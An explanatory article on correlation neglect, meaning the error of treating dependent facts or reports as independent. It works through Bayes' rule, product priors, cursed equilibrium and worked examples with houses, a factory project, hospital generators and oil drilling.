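# Correlation neglect in belief updating and decisions

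## What correlation neglect is

Correlation neglect is the error of treating things that vary together as if they were independent. For example, an investor might buy two shares that tend to fall on the same days and believe that the second protects him against losses on the first. A newspaper reader makes the same error if three papers reprint one press agency's story and she counts them as three separate confirmations. Most of the research consists of laboratory experiments and mathematical models in economics, though psychologists had described a similar error by 1973.

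The investor and the reader make different mistakes. The investor is wrong about the shares themselves, and would be even if he never opened a newspaper. The reader's beliefs may have been accurate until that morning, but she misjudges how much three stories should change them. Distinguishing these mistakes requires a few ideas from probability.

### Tables, marginals and Bayes' rule

Imagine a town with 100 old houses and a patient inspector who checks every one for a leaking roof and for damp walls. The inspector counts:

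| | Damp walls | Dry walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking roof | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound roof | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A state is a way the world can be. Here a state is a combination of two facts about a house, whether its roof leaks and whether its walls are damp, so there are four states. Dividing the four inner numbers by 100 gives the joint distribution, the probability of each combination for a house picked at random. The totals along the edges give the marginals, the probability of each fact alone. 20% of houses have a leaking roof, and 30% have damp walls.

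A conditional probability is the probability of one fact among the cases where another holds. Of the 20 houses with a leaking roof, 15 are damp, so the probability of damp given a leak is 75%. Among the 80 houses with a sound roof, it is just under 19%. Two facts are independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. The joint distribution equals the product of the marginals if and only if the facts are independent. Multiplying here gives 20% × 30% = 6% for houses with both defects, but the inspector found 15%.

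The marginals alone cannot reveal this relationship. A town with 6 houses in the top left cell and 14, 24 and 56 in the others would have the same totals, but its roofs and walls would be unrelated. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show two twelve-cell tables with the same marginals. In one table the variables are independent, while in the other, three of the twelve combinations never occur. This matters in practice because marginals are often easier to learn. A roofer can tell a newcomer how many roofs leak, and a plasterer how many walls are damp, without anybody having counted the houses that have both.

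The remaining tools concern change of belief. A prior is the probability that a person gives to something before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule links them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which Orloff and Bloom, in *Bayesian Updating*, define as the probability of an event divided by the probability of its alternative:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

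The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The prior odds that a randomly chosen house has a leaking roof are 20 to 80, or 1/4. Damp walls are four times as common in houses with leaking roofs as in houses with sound ones (75% against 18.75%), so the Bayes factor for damp walls is 4. If the house has damp walls, the posterior odds are therefore 4 × 1/4 = 1, a probability of one half. This matches the table, where 15 of the 30 damp houses have a leaking roof.

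The prior matters even when the evidence is strong. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, and certain eye features occur in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. The features multiply the odds by ten, but a person who has them still has only a 0.00066 probability of having the syndrome, about 1 in 1,500. Someone who started with a prior ten times too high would end up with a probability almost ten times too high, even if they updated on the evidence correctly.

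### A wrong prior and a wrong reading of the evidence

Now a buyer arrives in the town. He is the receiver, the person who gets information and then decides. The adviser, here a surveyor, chooses what he learns. Papers on persuasion call her the "sender". Her interests may differ from his; for example, she might care only about the condition of the walls while he cares only about the roof.

Suppose the buyer knows both marginals but has never thought about how water gets into walls. He multiplies them and believes that 6% of houses have both defects. This is neglect over states. The prior he gets by multiplying the marginals, called the product prior, is off by nine percentage points in every cell of the table, too high in two cells and too low in the other two. It is wrong before he receives any information. If he then sees damp walls, he applies Bayes' rule correctly but still gets the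 wrong answer. He believes damp is equally common under both kinds of roof, so he keeps the chance of a leak at 20%, when it is 50%.

Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a receiver of this sort. He knows the correct marginals and understands how the adviser chooses her recommendations. His only error is to start from a joint distribution in which the two facts are independent.

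A second buyer has the inspector's full table, so his prior is right. He asks a neighbor about the roof. Neighbors report a leak for 60% of leaking roofs and, by mistake, for 20% of sound ones. One report of a leak therefore has a Bayes factor of 3 and raises the odds from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of about 43%. Then a second neighbor reports a leak. If she looked at the roof herself, her report also has a Bayes factor of 3, and the probability rises to 69%. If she is only repeating what the first neighbor told her, her report adds no information and the probability stays at 43%. A buyer who says 69% in that case commits neglect over reports, or double counting, because he treats reports from a shared source as independent.

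Two neighbors who have never met will still agree more often than they would by chance, because they are looking at the same roof. With the numbers above, each reports a leak for 28 houses in 100, and both do so for about 10, compared with about 8 if their reports were unrelated. This agreement isn't a problem for the buyer, since it is what makes the reports informative. A problem arises if the reports are still dependent once the state is fixed, so that one neighbor's mistake about a sound roof makes the other's more likely. The buyer can therefore multiply their Bayes factors only if the reports are independent given the state, or conditionally independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) uses "correlation" throughout to mean dependence given the state, and only when it is positive.

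Wittgenstein illustrated the mistake with a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls the example in a footnote because its model makes an independence assumption. The model estimates the probability that a system is conscious from many indicators, which it treats as conditionally independent. Its makers think this is unrealistic, but they judged that specifying how the indicators depend on one another would be much harder and would risk fitting the model too closely to its data. Knowingly assuming independence as a simplification, after considering the drawbacks, differs from failing to notice the dependence, even when the arithmetic is the same.

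Most of the literature is about correlation between reports, as Senkov and Kerman note when distinguishing their own work. The news is probably a large part of the reason. Enke and Zimmermann open with newspapers and television programs that draw on the same agencies, and with friends whose opinions all come from one acquaintance. Political economists had already used the idea in 2015, when Ortoleva and Snowberg connected double counting with overconfident and ideologically extreme voters, and Levy and Razin connected it with polarization. A more technical reason is that standard models of persuasion assume that adviser and receiver care about the same single fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty. With one fact at issue, a modeler can put neglected correlation only in the reports.

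Recent work on people who take advice from AI systems uses the same definition. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who neglects correlation treats her own signal and the AI's as conditionally independent although they overlap, so she mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) specifies that such a worker gives the AI's evidence the same weight no matter how much of it she already had.

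### Two errors that resemble it

Illusory correlation is nearly the reverse of correlation neglect, since it means seeing a link that is absent. In a 1976 experiment, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read about 26 acts by members of a large group and 13 by members of a small one. The proportion of bad acts was the same in both groups, but the readers overestimated how many of the bad acts came from the small group.

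The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating a combination more likely than one of its parts, such as thinking that more houses have both a leaking roof and damp walls than have a leaking roof. No joint distribution allows this. The product prior is a consistent joint distribution, but it describes the town inaccurately. Multiplying marginals can't produce the fallacy, because the product of two probabilities is never larger than either one.

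### How the idea developed

In an early observation from psychology, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people trust a prediction more when the information behind it is consistent. Highly correlated scores usually look consistent, but their correlation also means that they contain less information than uncorrelated scores of the same quality. In a hypothetical example, two tests each correlate 0.4 with college grades. If the tests are uncorrelated with each other, the best combination of them correlates 0.57 with grades. If they correlate 0.8 with each other, the best combination correlates only 0.42 with grades.

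Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict a student's grade average from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told the subjects that one pair was highly correlated, that the other was not, and that all the tests predicted college performance equally well. Across the whole range of scores, subjects were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, even though they had less reason to be. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to the appeal of a coherent profile. Their explanation doesn't involve people multiplying probabilities as if the tests were independent, so it is a precursor to the modern idea of correlation neglect.

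In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) developed a formal version of this idea in game theory to explain the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to pay more than the object is worth. When bidders each have private information about an object's common value, winning suggests that the object is worth less than the winner thought, because everyone else's information led them to bid less. They proposed that players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know.

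Eyster and Rabin illustrate it with a used car at a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and sells only if it is a lemon. A "fully cursed" buyer knows that half of all cars are lemons and that half of all sellers agree to sell, but sees no connection between the two. He thinks that a car on offer is a peach half the time and therefore worth $1,500 on average, so he buys, and always gets a lemon. Eyster and Rabin let a parameter χ run from 0, for a buyer who fully understands the connection, to 1, for one who misses it entirely. The buyer values a car on offer at $1,500 × χ, so he buys when χ is above 2/3.

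Like the naive house buyer, the fully cursed buyer combines two correct marginal distributions as though they were unrelated. But he misses the correlation between a fact and the evidence for it. The seller's willingness to sell is evidence about the car, and he infers nothing from it, whereas someone who double-counts evidence infers too much. Neglecting correlation can therefore make people respond too much or too little to information, depending on which correlation they ignore.

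Eyster and Rabin report that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fit the experiments they examined better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment. They concede that the idea's predictions can depend on seemingly artificial choices in how one writes a game down.

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, offer a more general account of why people drop such connections. They represent the relations between variables as a graph of causes and effects, and assume that a person can follow only some of its paths. In their auction, two bidders each have a private signal, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals. A careful bidder reasons that if she wins, the other bid was low, and therefore so was the signal behind it. The limited bidder works out her chance of winning correctly but doesn't update her beliefs about the rival's bid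 and signal, because she draws no conclusions from events that are still hypothetical, such as winning. Ellis and Spiegler show that a person who reasons this way about several unknowns will exhibit correlation neglect. The account also fits the laboratory finding that people bid more sensibly in ascending auctions, where they observe the rival's bid instead of having to imagine it.

Experiments that directly test correlation neglect date mostly from 2009 to 2019, and they cover both correlated states and correlated reports. The work on states includes investment studies such as Kallir and Sonsino (2009) and Eyster and Weizsäcker's *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice* (2016), which tested whether people account for how two assets move together and found that they mostly do not. Eyster and Weizsäcker define the error as treating correlated variables as uncorrelated and model it by multiplying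 the marginals, as the house buyer does. Enke and Zimmermann's experiments are the best-known work on reports. Senkov and Kerman apply the multiplied prior outside investment, to a receiver whose adviser knows about his mistake and plans her disclosures around it.

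## Writing down the prior of someone who assumes independence

Senkov and Kerman illustrate neglect over states with a company deciding whether to build a factory. The project may be profitable or loss-making, and sustainable or unsustainable. To look environmentally responsible, the company asks a sustainability consultant to recommend continuing or terminating the project. The company cares only about money, so its payoff is 1 if it continues a profitable project or terminates a loss-making one, and 0 otherwise. The consultant's payoff is 1 if the company continues a sustainable project or terminates an unsustainable one, regardless of profit.

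The true probabilities are:

| | Loss-making | Profitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Sustainable | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The company knows the totals, so it knows that 35% of such projects are sustainable and 30% are profitable. But it understands too little about sustainability to see a connection with profit, so it multiplies. It gives a project that is both sustainable and profitable a probability of 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105, and it fills in the other cells in the same way:

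| | Loss-making | Profitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.455 | 0.195 | 0.65 |
| Sustainable | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

This product prior differs from the true table by 4.5 percentage points in every cell, too high in two and too low in the other two. In reality, 43% of sustainable projects make a profit (0.15 out of 0.35), compared with 23% of unsustainable ones. The company expects 30% in both groups.

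### Where the company and the consultant agree

The parties' interests are aligned in two states. Both want to continue the project if it is sustainable and profitable, and both want to terminate it if it is unsustainable and loss-making. In the two misaligned states, one party wants to continue and the other wants to terminate.

| State | Company wants to | Consultant wants to | True | Product prior | Change |
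|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | terminate | terminate | 0.50 | 0.455 | −0.045 |
| Sustainable, profitable | continue | continue | 0.15 | 0.105 | −0.045 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | continue | terminate | 0.15 | 0.195 | +0.045 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | terminate | continue | 0.20 | 0.245 | +0.045 |

The company underestimates the probability of both aligned states and overestimates that of both misaligned ones. It thinks it and the consultant want the same thing 56% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. So it is more suspicious of her than it should be, and she has to allow for that when she plans her recommendations.

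### One number for the whole error

Senkov and Kerman prove that the errors in a two-by-two table always follow this pattern. Call the change in the sustainable and profitable cell c. The proof needs only the totals, which are the same in both tables:

1. The sustainable row adds up to 0.35 in both tables. If its profitable cell changes by c, its loss-making cell must change by −c.
2. The profitable column adds up to 0.30 in both tables, so the unsustainable and profitable cell must also change by −c.
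3. The unsustainable row adds up to 0.65 in both tables. One of its cells has changed by −c, so the unsustainable and loss-making cell must change by c.

The probability of each aligned state therefore changes by c and that of each misaligned state by −c. Here c is −0.045, so the total probability of the aligned states changes by 2c, or −0.09.

Multiplying the marginals determines the size of c, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Any belief with the right marginals differs from a true two-by-two table by a single number in this way. For example, a company that noticed half of the connection between sustainability and profit would have a shift of −0.0225.

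That size is the covariance of the two facts with its sign reversed. If each fact scores 1 when it is true of a project and 0 when it is not, the covariance is the average product of the two scores minus the product of their averages. The product of the scores is 1 only for projects that are both sustainable and profitable, so its average is 0.15. The scores themselves average 0.35 and 0.30, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.105 = 0.045. The product prior minus the truth, c, is therefore −0.045. When the two facts are positively correlated, as here, the company sees too little agreement between itself and the consultant. If sustainable projects were less profitable than others, c would be positive and the company would see too much.

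You can also compute c without the marginals by multiplying the two misaligned probabilities and subtracting the product of the two aligned ones. For the factory, this gives 0.15 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.15 = −0.045. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same story with different numbers. Its true probabilities, in the same order as in the first table, are 0.25, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30, so c is 0.10 × 0.35 − 0.25 × 0.30 = −0.04.

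### How large the error can be

The marginals limit c because no true probability can be negative. The true probability of an aligned state is its product-prior probability minus c, so c can be at most 0.105, the smaller of the two aligned product-prior probabilities. The true probability of a misaligned state is its product-prior probability plus c. The smaller misaligned product-prior probability is 0.195, so c must be at least −0.195.

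The company and the consultant agree 95% of the time at the lower limit, where every profitable project is sustainable, and 35% of the time at the upper limit, where no project is both profitable and sustainable. The marginals are compatible with any rate of agreement in between.

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Ebert and Köster (2023), in *On correlated lotteries in economic applications*, write the same table in terms of the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For the factory, that product is about 0.219, so the correlation is about 0.21. The limits on c become limits on the correlation, called Fréchet bounds, which are −0.48 and 0.89 for these marginals.

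The further the marginals are from one half, the tighter the bounds on the correlation tend to be. In an example from Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, one lottery pays 216 with probability 0.1 and 96 otherwise, and another pays 120 with probability 0.9 and 90 otherwise. Their correlation can be as low as −1 but no higher than 1/9. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore nearly the maximum for this pair but could be weak for another pair, so comparing correlations between tables with different marginals is risky.

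The shift c has a similar weakness, because it is measured in percentage points. Suppose two faults always occur together, in one machine out of 100. Under the product prior, the chance of finding both is one in 10,000, when it is actually one in 100. The shift is just under one percentage point, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. For rare combinations, it is better to report the ratio of the two probabilities as well.

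### Facts with more than two values

With larger tables, one number is no longer enough. Suppose the company grades sustainability as low, medium or high, and only medium projects make money, because low ones incur fines and high ones cost too much to build:

| Sustainability | Loss-making | Profitable | Error, loss-making | Error, profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
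| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| High | 0.25 | 0 | −0.075 | +0.075 |

The errors are again the product prior minus the truth. The errors in each row and column sum to zero because the product prior has the right marginals. A table with m rows and n columns therefore has (m − 1) × (n − 1) errors that can vary freely, which is one for a two-by-two table, two for this table, and four for a three-by-three table.

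The covariance here is zero. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the average grade is 2 among all projects and also 2 among the profitable ones, so a higher grade doesn't go with more profit overall. But profit still depends on the grade, since a medium project has a 60% chance of making money and the others have none. An analyst who concluded from the zero covariance that multiplying the marginal probabilities was safe would get every cell wrong. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues prove that, for variables with finitely many outcomes, the correlation determines the whole joint distribution only if both variables have exactly two values. The correlation also fully describes the dependence between two jointly normal variables.

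The simple split between aligned and misaligned states also breaks down. If the consultant wants to continue medium and high projects, there are three misaligned states. The company overrates the probability that a project is low and profitable or medium and loss-making, but underrates the probability that it is high and loss-making. One can still add up the errors over all aligned states, whose total probability falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Senkov and Kerman expect that more states would complicate their analysis without adding much to its qualitative results, but their lemma, at least, does not carry over as it stands.

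### The closest independent distribution

Why study this particular wrong prior, when there are endless ways to be wrong about a table? One reason is that it is the most accurate belief available to someone who insists on independence. The usual measure of accuracy is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each state, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, then average these logarithms using the true probabilities:

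relative entropy = sum over states of: true probability × ln(true probability ÷ believed probability)

It is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Now take any belief in which the two facts are independent, with whatever marginals the believer likes. For each state, the ratio inside the logarithm splits into three factors: the true probability divided by the product prior, the true marginal of sustainability divided by the believed one, and the true marginal of profitability divided by the believed one. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the relative entropy splits as well:

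relative entropy = mutual information + error in the sustainability marginal + error in the profitability marginal

The two errors are relative entropies, so neither can be negative, and both are zero only if the believed marginals are correct. The best independent belief is therefore the product prior, which has the true marginals. Even this belief differs from the true prior by the mutual information of the two facts, which measures how much one fact reveals about the other.

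For the factory, the mutual information is about 0.021 with natural logarithms, or 0.030 bits. A company that assumed independence and also thought half of all projects were sustainable would be further from the truth, at about 0.066.

### Why experience may not help

Whether a company notices the pattern after watching many projects depends on what it considered possible at the start.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who learn by Bayes' rule but whose hypotheses don't include the truth. In one example, a buyer makes an offer and then observes both the seller's asking price and what the object is worth to her, even if there is no trade. Price and value are correlated, but they are independent under every hypothesis she considers. Esponda and Pouzo show that a Bayesian's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, so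 this buyer comes to believe in the product of the true marginals. Their framework includes fully cursed play, the behavior of the used-car buyer who always gets a lemon, as a special case.

The same reasoning works for the company. Suppose it is certain of independence and gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that 35% of projects are sustainable and that 50% are. The relative entropies differ by about 0.046, so after t projects the odds in favor of 35% are typically around e to the power 0.046t. These odds are close to 100 to 1 after 100 projects, so the company learns the marginals quickly.

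A company that assumes independence learns nothing from project records about the connection between sustainability and profitability. Under this assumption, the probability of a set of records depends only on how many projects were sustainable and how many were profitable, so shuffling the profit figures among the projects would leave the company's posterior unchanged.

This result depends on the company being certain of the product prior. If it gave the true table even a 1% chance at the start and the product prior the other 99%, the odds would shift toward the truth by a factor of about 8 over 100 projects and about 31,000 over 500, ending at roughly 300 to 1 in favor of the truth. Only a starting probability of exactly zero can't be raised by evidence, because Bayes' rule updates by multiplying the starting probability.

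This is also where the account is most open to objection. A company that compared its forecast with its records would expect about 53 of 500 projects to be both sustainable and profitable but find about 75. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) argues that if the smallest relative entropy is above zero, even the best-fitting hypotheses mispredict what the person observes. On that view, a person who checks her beliefs against the data should not go on holding them. Esponda and Pouzo's buyer only compares her hypotheses with one another. One of them always fits best, and she never checks whether it predicts the data accurately.

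Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles down, it settles on a choice that is optimal given the best-fitting beliefs, but they do not prove that it always settles down. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) reports the same conditional result for many problems in which the decision maker considers only the present. Convergence is hard to guarantee when people's choices affect what they see. This problem does not arise for a company that sees how every project would have turned out, whatever it decided.

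### A graph with a missing link

Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, treats the product prior as one case of a more general kind of error. As Ellis and Spiegler do, he represents a person's view of the world with a graph of causes and effects whose arrows cannot form a loop. He calculates the person's beliefs by taking the true probability of each variable given the variables with arrows pointing to it, and multiplying these together.

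With an arrow from sustainability to profitability, the prior comes from multiplying the true probability that a project is sustainable by the true probability that a sustainable project is profitable, which gives the true table. An arrow in the opposite direction gives the same table, so for two variables it matters only whether there is a link. Without a link, multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives the product prior.

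This makes the product prior different from a fixed wrong prior, which a person would hold in any environment. Spiegler's decision maker has a rule that converts the truth into a belief, so both his belief and its error change when the truth changes. If sustainable projects became more profitable next year, the company would adjust its marginals but still assume independence. The framework captures only missed or misplaced connections. It cannot represent illusory correlation, because a person who adds an unnecessary link fits it to the true distribution and finds no relationship there.

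Spiegler applies the missing link to a buyer bidding for an object. The seller's asking price equals his valuation, and the object is worth a fixed amount more to the buyer. Like the fully cursed buyer of used cars, this buyer sees no link between the seller's willingness to sell and the object's worth. Suppose the seller's valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the object is worth 0.1 more to the buyer. The best bid is 0.10, with an average gain of 0.005. The buyer who misses the link bids 0.30 and expects to gain 0.09, but he loses 0.015 on average, because sellers who accept 0.30 have objects worth only 0.15 to them on average.

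A missing link between things outside a person's control is relatively easy to analyze, because her beliefs don't depend on what she does. A reversed arrow is harder, because her beliefs can depend on her actions. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes Spiegler's example of a person who mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause, and who can take a supplement that hides the symptom. If she never takes it, she sees the symptom and the disease together and concludes that the supplement would help. If she always takes it, the symptom and its correlation with the disease disappear, and she concludes that the supplement is useless. She settles on taking it some of the time.

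A missing link between two variables can also distort beliefs about other variables. Suppose a business magazine gives an award to every project that is both sustainable and profitable. The company knows this rule and both marginals, but it predicts that 10.5% of projects will win an award when 15% do. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that a person's average estimates are right, whatever the true distribution, if and only if his graph links every pair of variables that he regards as causes of a third.

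Wrongly assuming independence still gives the correct value for some quantities. If the magazine instead gave one star for sustainability and one for profitability, the average would be 0.65 stars under either table, because the average of a sum depends only on the marginals. For the same reason, Ambuehl and colleagues report, a wrong graph still gives correct averages if all the variables are jointly normal. The error appears when the effect of one fact depends on the other.

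Spiegler also asks how the person could fit such a graph to the world without discovering that it is wrong. One answer is that the person looks up the share of projects that are sustainable and the share that are profitable, then multiplies them, because his picture of the world gives him no reason to look up both at once. Another is that his data are incomplete. If the environmental office keeps one list and the finance office another, and nobody can match the entries, he might fill each gap with a random draw from the other list. His completed records would then show independence, and he would have no evidence against it. Both explanations are theoretical, as is most economic work on people with wrong causal models, which Ambuehl and colleagues attribute to economists having only begun to run experiments on the topic.

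### Two mistakes in applying the procedure

The sign of c depends on how the states are labeled. In the table above, the aligned states lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, but they move to the other diagonal if the profitable column comes first. Anyone who still treats the original diagonal as aligned will get +0.045 and wrongly conclude that the company sees too much agreement. Scoring each fact 1 when the party that cares about it wants to continue avoids this mistake, because c is then always minus the covariance.

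Changing the consultant's interests has the same effect as changing the labels. If the consultant worked for a group that wanted the sustainable projects stopped, the aligned states would be the two that are now misaligned. The company's beliefs would stay the same, but c would be +0.045.

The other mistake is to read wrong marginals as neglect. Consider an overoptimistic company that thinks half of its projects are profitable and gives the four states, in the order of the first table, probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25. Like the naive company, it underestimates the probability that a project is unsustainable and loss-making and overestimates the probability that one is unsustainable and profitable. A researcher who asked only about unsustainable projects might diagnose neglect. But this company also underestimates the probability of sustainable, loss-making projects, and its errors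 sum to −0.20 in the loss-making column and +0.20 in the profitable one. With a pure product prior, both sums would be zero. The covariance implied by the company's beliefs is 0.25 − 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.075, larger than the true 0.045, so the company exaggerates the connection between sustainability and profitability.

Such errors are easy to make. For instance, a company that learns the profits only of projects it went ahead with will have the marginal distribution for a selected group. A better test for neglect is therefore to ask a person for their marginals, multiply them, and compare the result with the joint probabilities the person states.

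## Finding where the receiver's conclusions and decisions go wrong

A company can hold the product prior for years without losing money, depending on what it learns and what it has to decide. To find any loss, we compute the company's posterior from each of the two factory tables and check whether both posteriors lead to the same action. If they don't, we use the true table to calculate what the difference costs.

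Assume for now that the information comes from people who have no stake in the decision and would tell any company the same thing. The naive company starts from the product prior, and a correct-prior company starts from the true table. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some evidence bears directly only on the fact the company cares about. Suppose an accountant predicts a profit for 80% of profitable projects and 20% of loss-making ones, and is equally accurate whether or not a project is sustainable. Her favorable forecast has a Bayes factor of 4. The prior odds of profit are 3 to 7 in both tables, so both companies update to odds of 12 to 7, a 63% probability of profit. Half of profitable projects are sustainable, compared with 29% of loss-making ones, so the forecast should also raise the estimate of sustainability from 35% to 42%. The naive company leaves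 it at 35%, but this error doesn't hurt a company that cares only about money.

The naive company keeps its estimate of the probability of profit at 30% whatever an inspector finds about the project's sustainability. The estimate should rise to 43% if the inspector certifies the project as sustainable and fall to 23% if the inspector finds it unsustainable.

A single piece of evidence can also bear on both facts. Suppose a bank lends to every project except those that are both unsustainable and loss-making. Half of all projects get a loan, and 60% of those are profitable. The naive company thinks that 54.5% get a loan and that 55% of those are profitable. After a loan, it raises its estimate of the chance that the project is profitable, but not by enough.

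| News | Probability of profit, true table | Probability of profit, product prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Favorable forecast | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Certified sustainable | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Found unsustainable | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Bank loan | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Senkov and Kerman's formula for the naive posterior is Bayes' rule with the product prior in place of the true one. Rewriting it with the shift c shows where the error comes from:

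naive odds of profit = [A + c × (s₁ − u₁)] ÷ [B − c × (s₀ − u₀)]

Here A is the true probability that the project is profitable and the news arrives, and B is the same for a loss-making project. The probability of the news is s₁ for sustainable, profitable projects and u₁ for unsustainable, profitable ones, and s₀ and u₀ are the same for loss-making projects. If sustainability doesn't change the probability of the news among profitable projects or among loss-making ones, both brackets with s and u are zero and the naive odds are correct. This is true of the accountant's forecast. For the bank loan, s₁, u₁ and s₀ are 1 and u₀ is 0, so the naive odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.245, while the correct odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.20.

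Since c is negative for the factory, the naive company underestimates profit after news more common among sustainable projects and overestimates it after news more common among unsustainable ones. Some news has both effects, and the errors can largely offset each other. For example, if the company learns that exactly one of the two facts is favorable, its estimate is 44%, close to the correct 43%.

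### A wrong belief that changes a decision

Suppose a profitable project gains 3, a loss-making one loses 2, and terminating gains nothing. If p is the probability of profit, a company should continue when 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.40. Without news, both companies terminate. After a certificate of sustainability, the company with the correct prior continues and expects to gain about 0.14. The naive company still puts p at 0.30 and terminates.

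Only 35% of projects are sustainable, so before the inspector's finding is known, the mistake lowers the expected payoff per project by 0.35 × 0.14, or about 0.05. Calculating from the true table gives the same number, 0.15 × 3 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.05.

With different payoffs, the error would not have changed the company's decision. Under Senkov and Kerman's payoffs of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the company continues only if the probability of profit is at least 50%. Both 30% and 43% are below that, so the naive company stops either way and loses nothing. After a certificate, neglect changes the decision only when the break-even probability lies between 30% and 43%.

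After a finding of unsustainability, the range is 0.23 to 0.30, and the naive company makes the opposite mistake. If the loss is only 1, the break-even probability is 0.25, so the company continues with projects found unsustainable. These lose about 0.08 each on average, or 0.50 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.05 averaged over all projects.

A naive company won't easily learn of these mistakes from experience. Four out of seven sustainable projects lose money, so if it terminates them all, it will usually find that it was right.

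### Decisions that depend on a combination

When a payoff depends on both facts at once, the product prior can mislead the receiver before any news arrives. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators for a planned power cut. Each fails to start with probability 0.10. They share a fuel supply, so both fail with probability 0.05, but a naive manager multiplies the two failure probabilities and gets 0.01. If losing all power would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000, but the manager thinks it is $1,000. A mobile generator that is certain to work rents for $3,000. He turns it down, which costs the hospital $2,000 on average.

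The manager would also overpay for a third generator on the same fuel supply. To match the figures above, suppose bad fuel stops every generator with probability 4.7%, and otherwise each fails independently with probability 5.6%. The third generator would reduce the chance of a total failure from 5% to 4.72%, saving about $280 on average. The manager thinks the chance would fall from 1% to 0.1%, saving $900, so he would buy it for $500.

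For any two events with probabilities p and q:

probability of both = p × q + covariance

probability of at least one = p + q − p × q − covariance

A naive receiver leaves out the covariance. When the correlation is positive, he understates the probability that both events happen and overstates the probability that at least one does by the same amount. The covariance of the generator failures is 0.04, so the manager thinks the probability that at least one will fail is 0.19, when it is actually 0.15. If the hospital needed both generators running, he would be too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. The same error of 0.04 makes his probability of at least one failure about a quarter too high, while his probability of both failing is a fifth of the true figure.

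Neglecting positive correlation between attempts also makes at least one success seem more likely than it is. *The Option to Drill Again* (Smith, 2003) shows that when a company explores an oil prospect through a series of attempts, every increase in dependence between them lowers the prospect's expected value. Suppose a company can drill twice, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35, and both succeed with probability 0.25. If one success is enough, the prospect pays off with probability 0.45. A company that treats the attempts as independent computes 0.58, because it overlooks that a first dry hole makes a second more likely.

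### When neglect changes no choice

In a two-by-two table, one calculation covers all these cases. Compare two actions, and for each state multiply the payoff advantage of one action over the other by the probability of the news in that state. If there is no news, use the payoff advantage alone. The average of the four products under the true probabilities is the true advantage. Then add the products for the two states in which both facts hold or neither does, subtract the other two, and call the result K:

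naive advantage = true advantage + c × K

The receiver makes a mistake if the true and naive advantages have opposite signs. For a certified project, the products are 3 and −2 for the two sustainable states and 0 for the others, so K is 3 + 2 = 5. Averaged over all projects, certified or not, the true advantage of continuing with the certified ones is 0.05, and the naive advantage is 0.05 − 0.045 × 5 = −0.175. For the mobile generator, K is $100,000 and c is −0.04, so a true advantage of $2,000 looks like a disadvantage of $2,000.

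A receiver decides correctly about a certified project once it notices enough of the connection to bring the shift below 0.01 in size. The company that noticed half of the connection has a shift of −0.0225, so it would still terminate the project.

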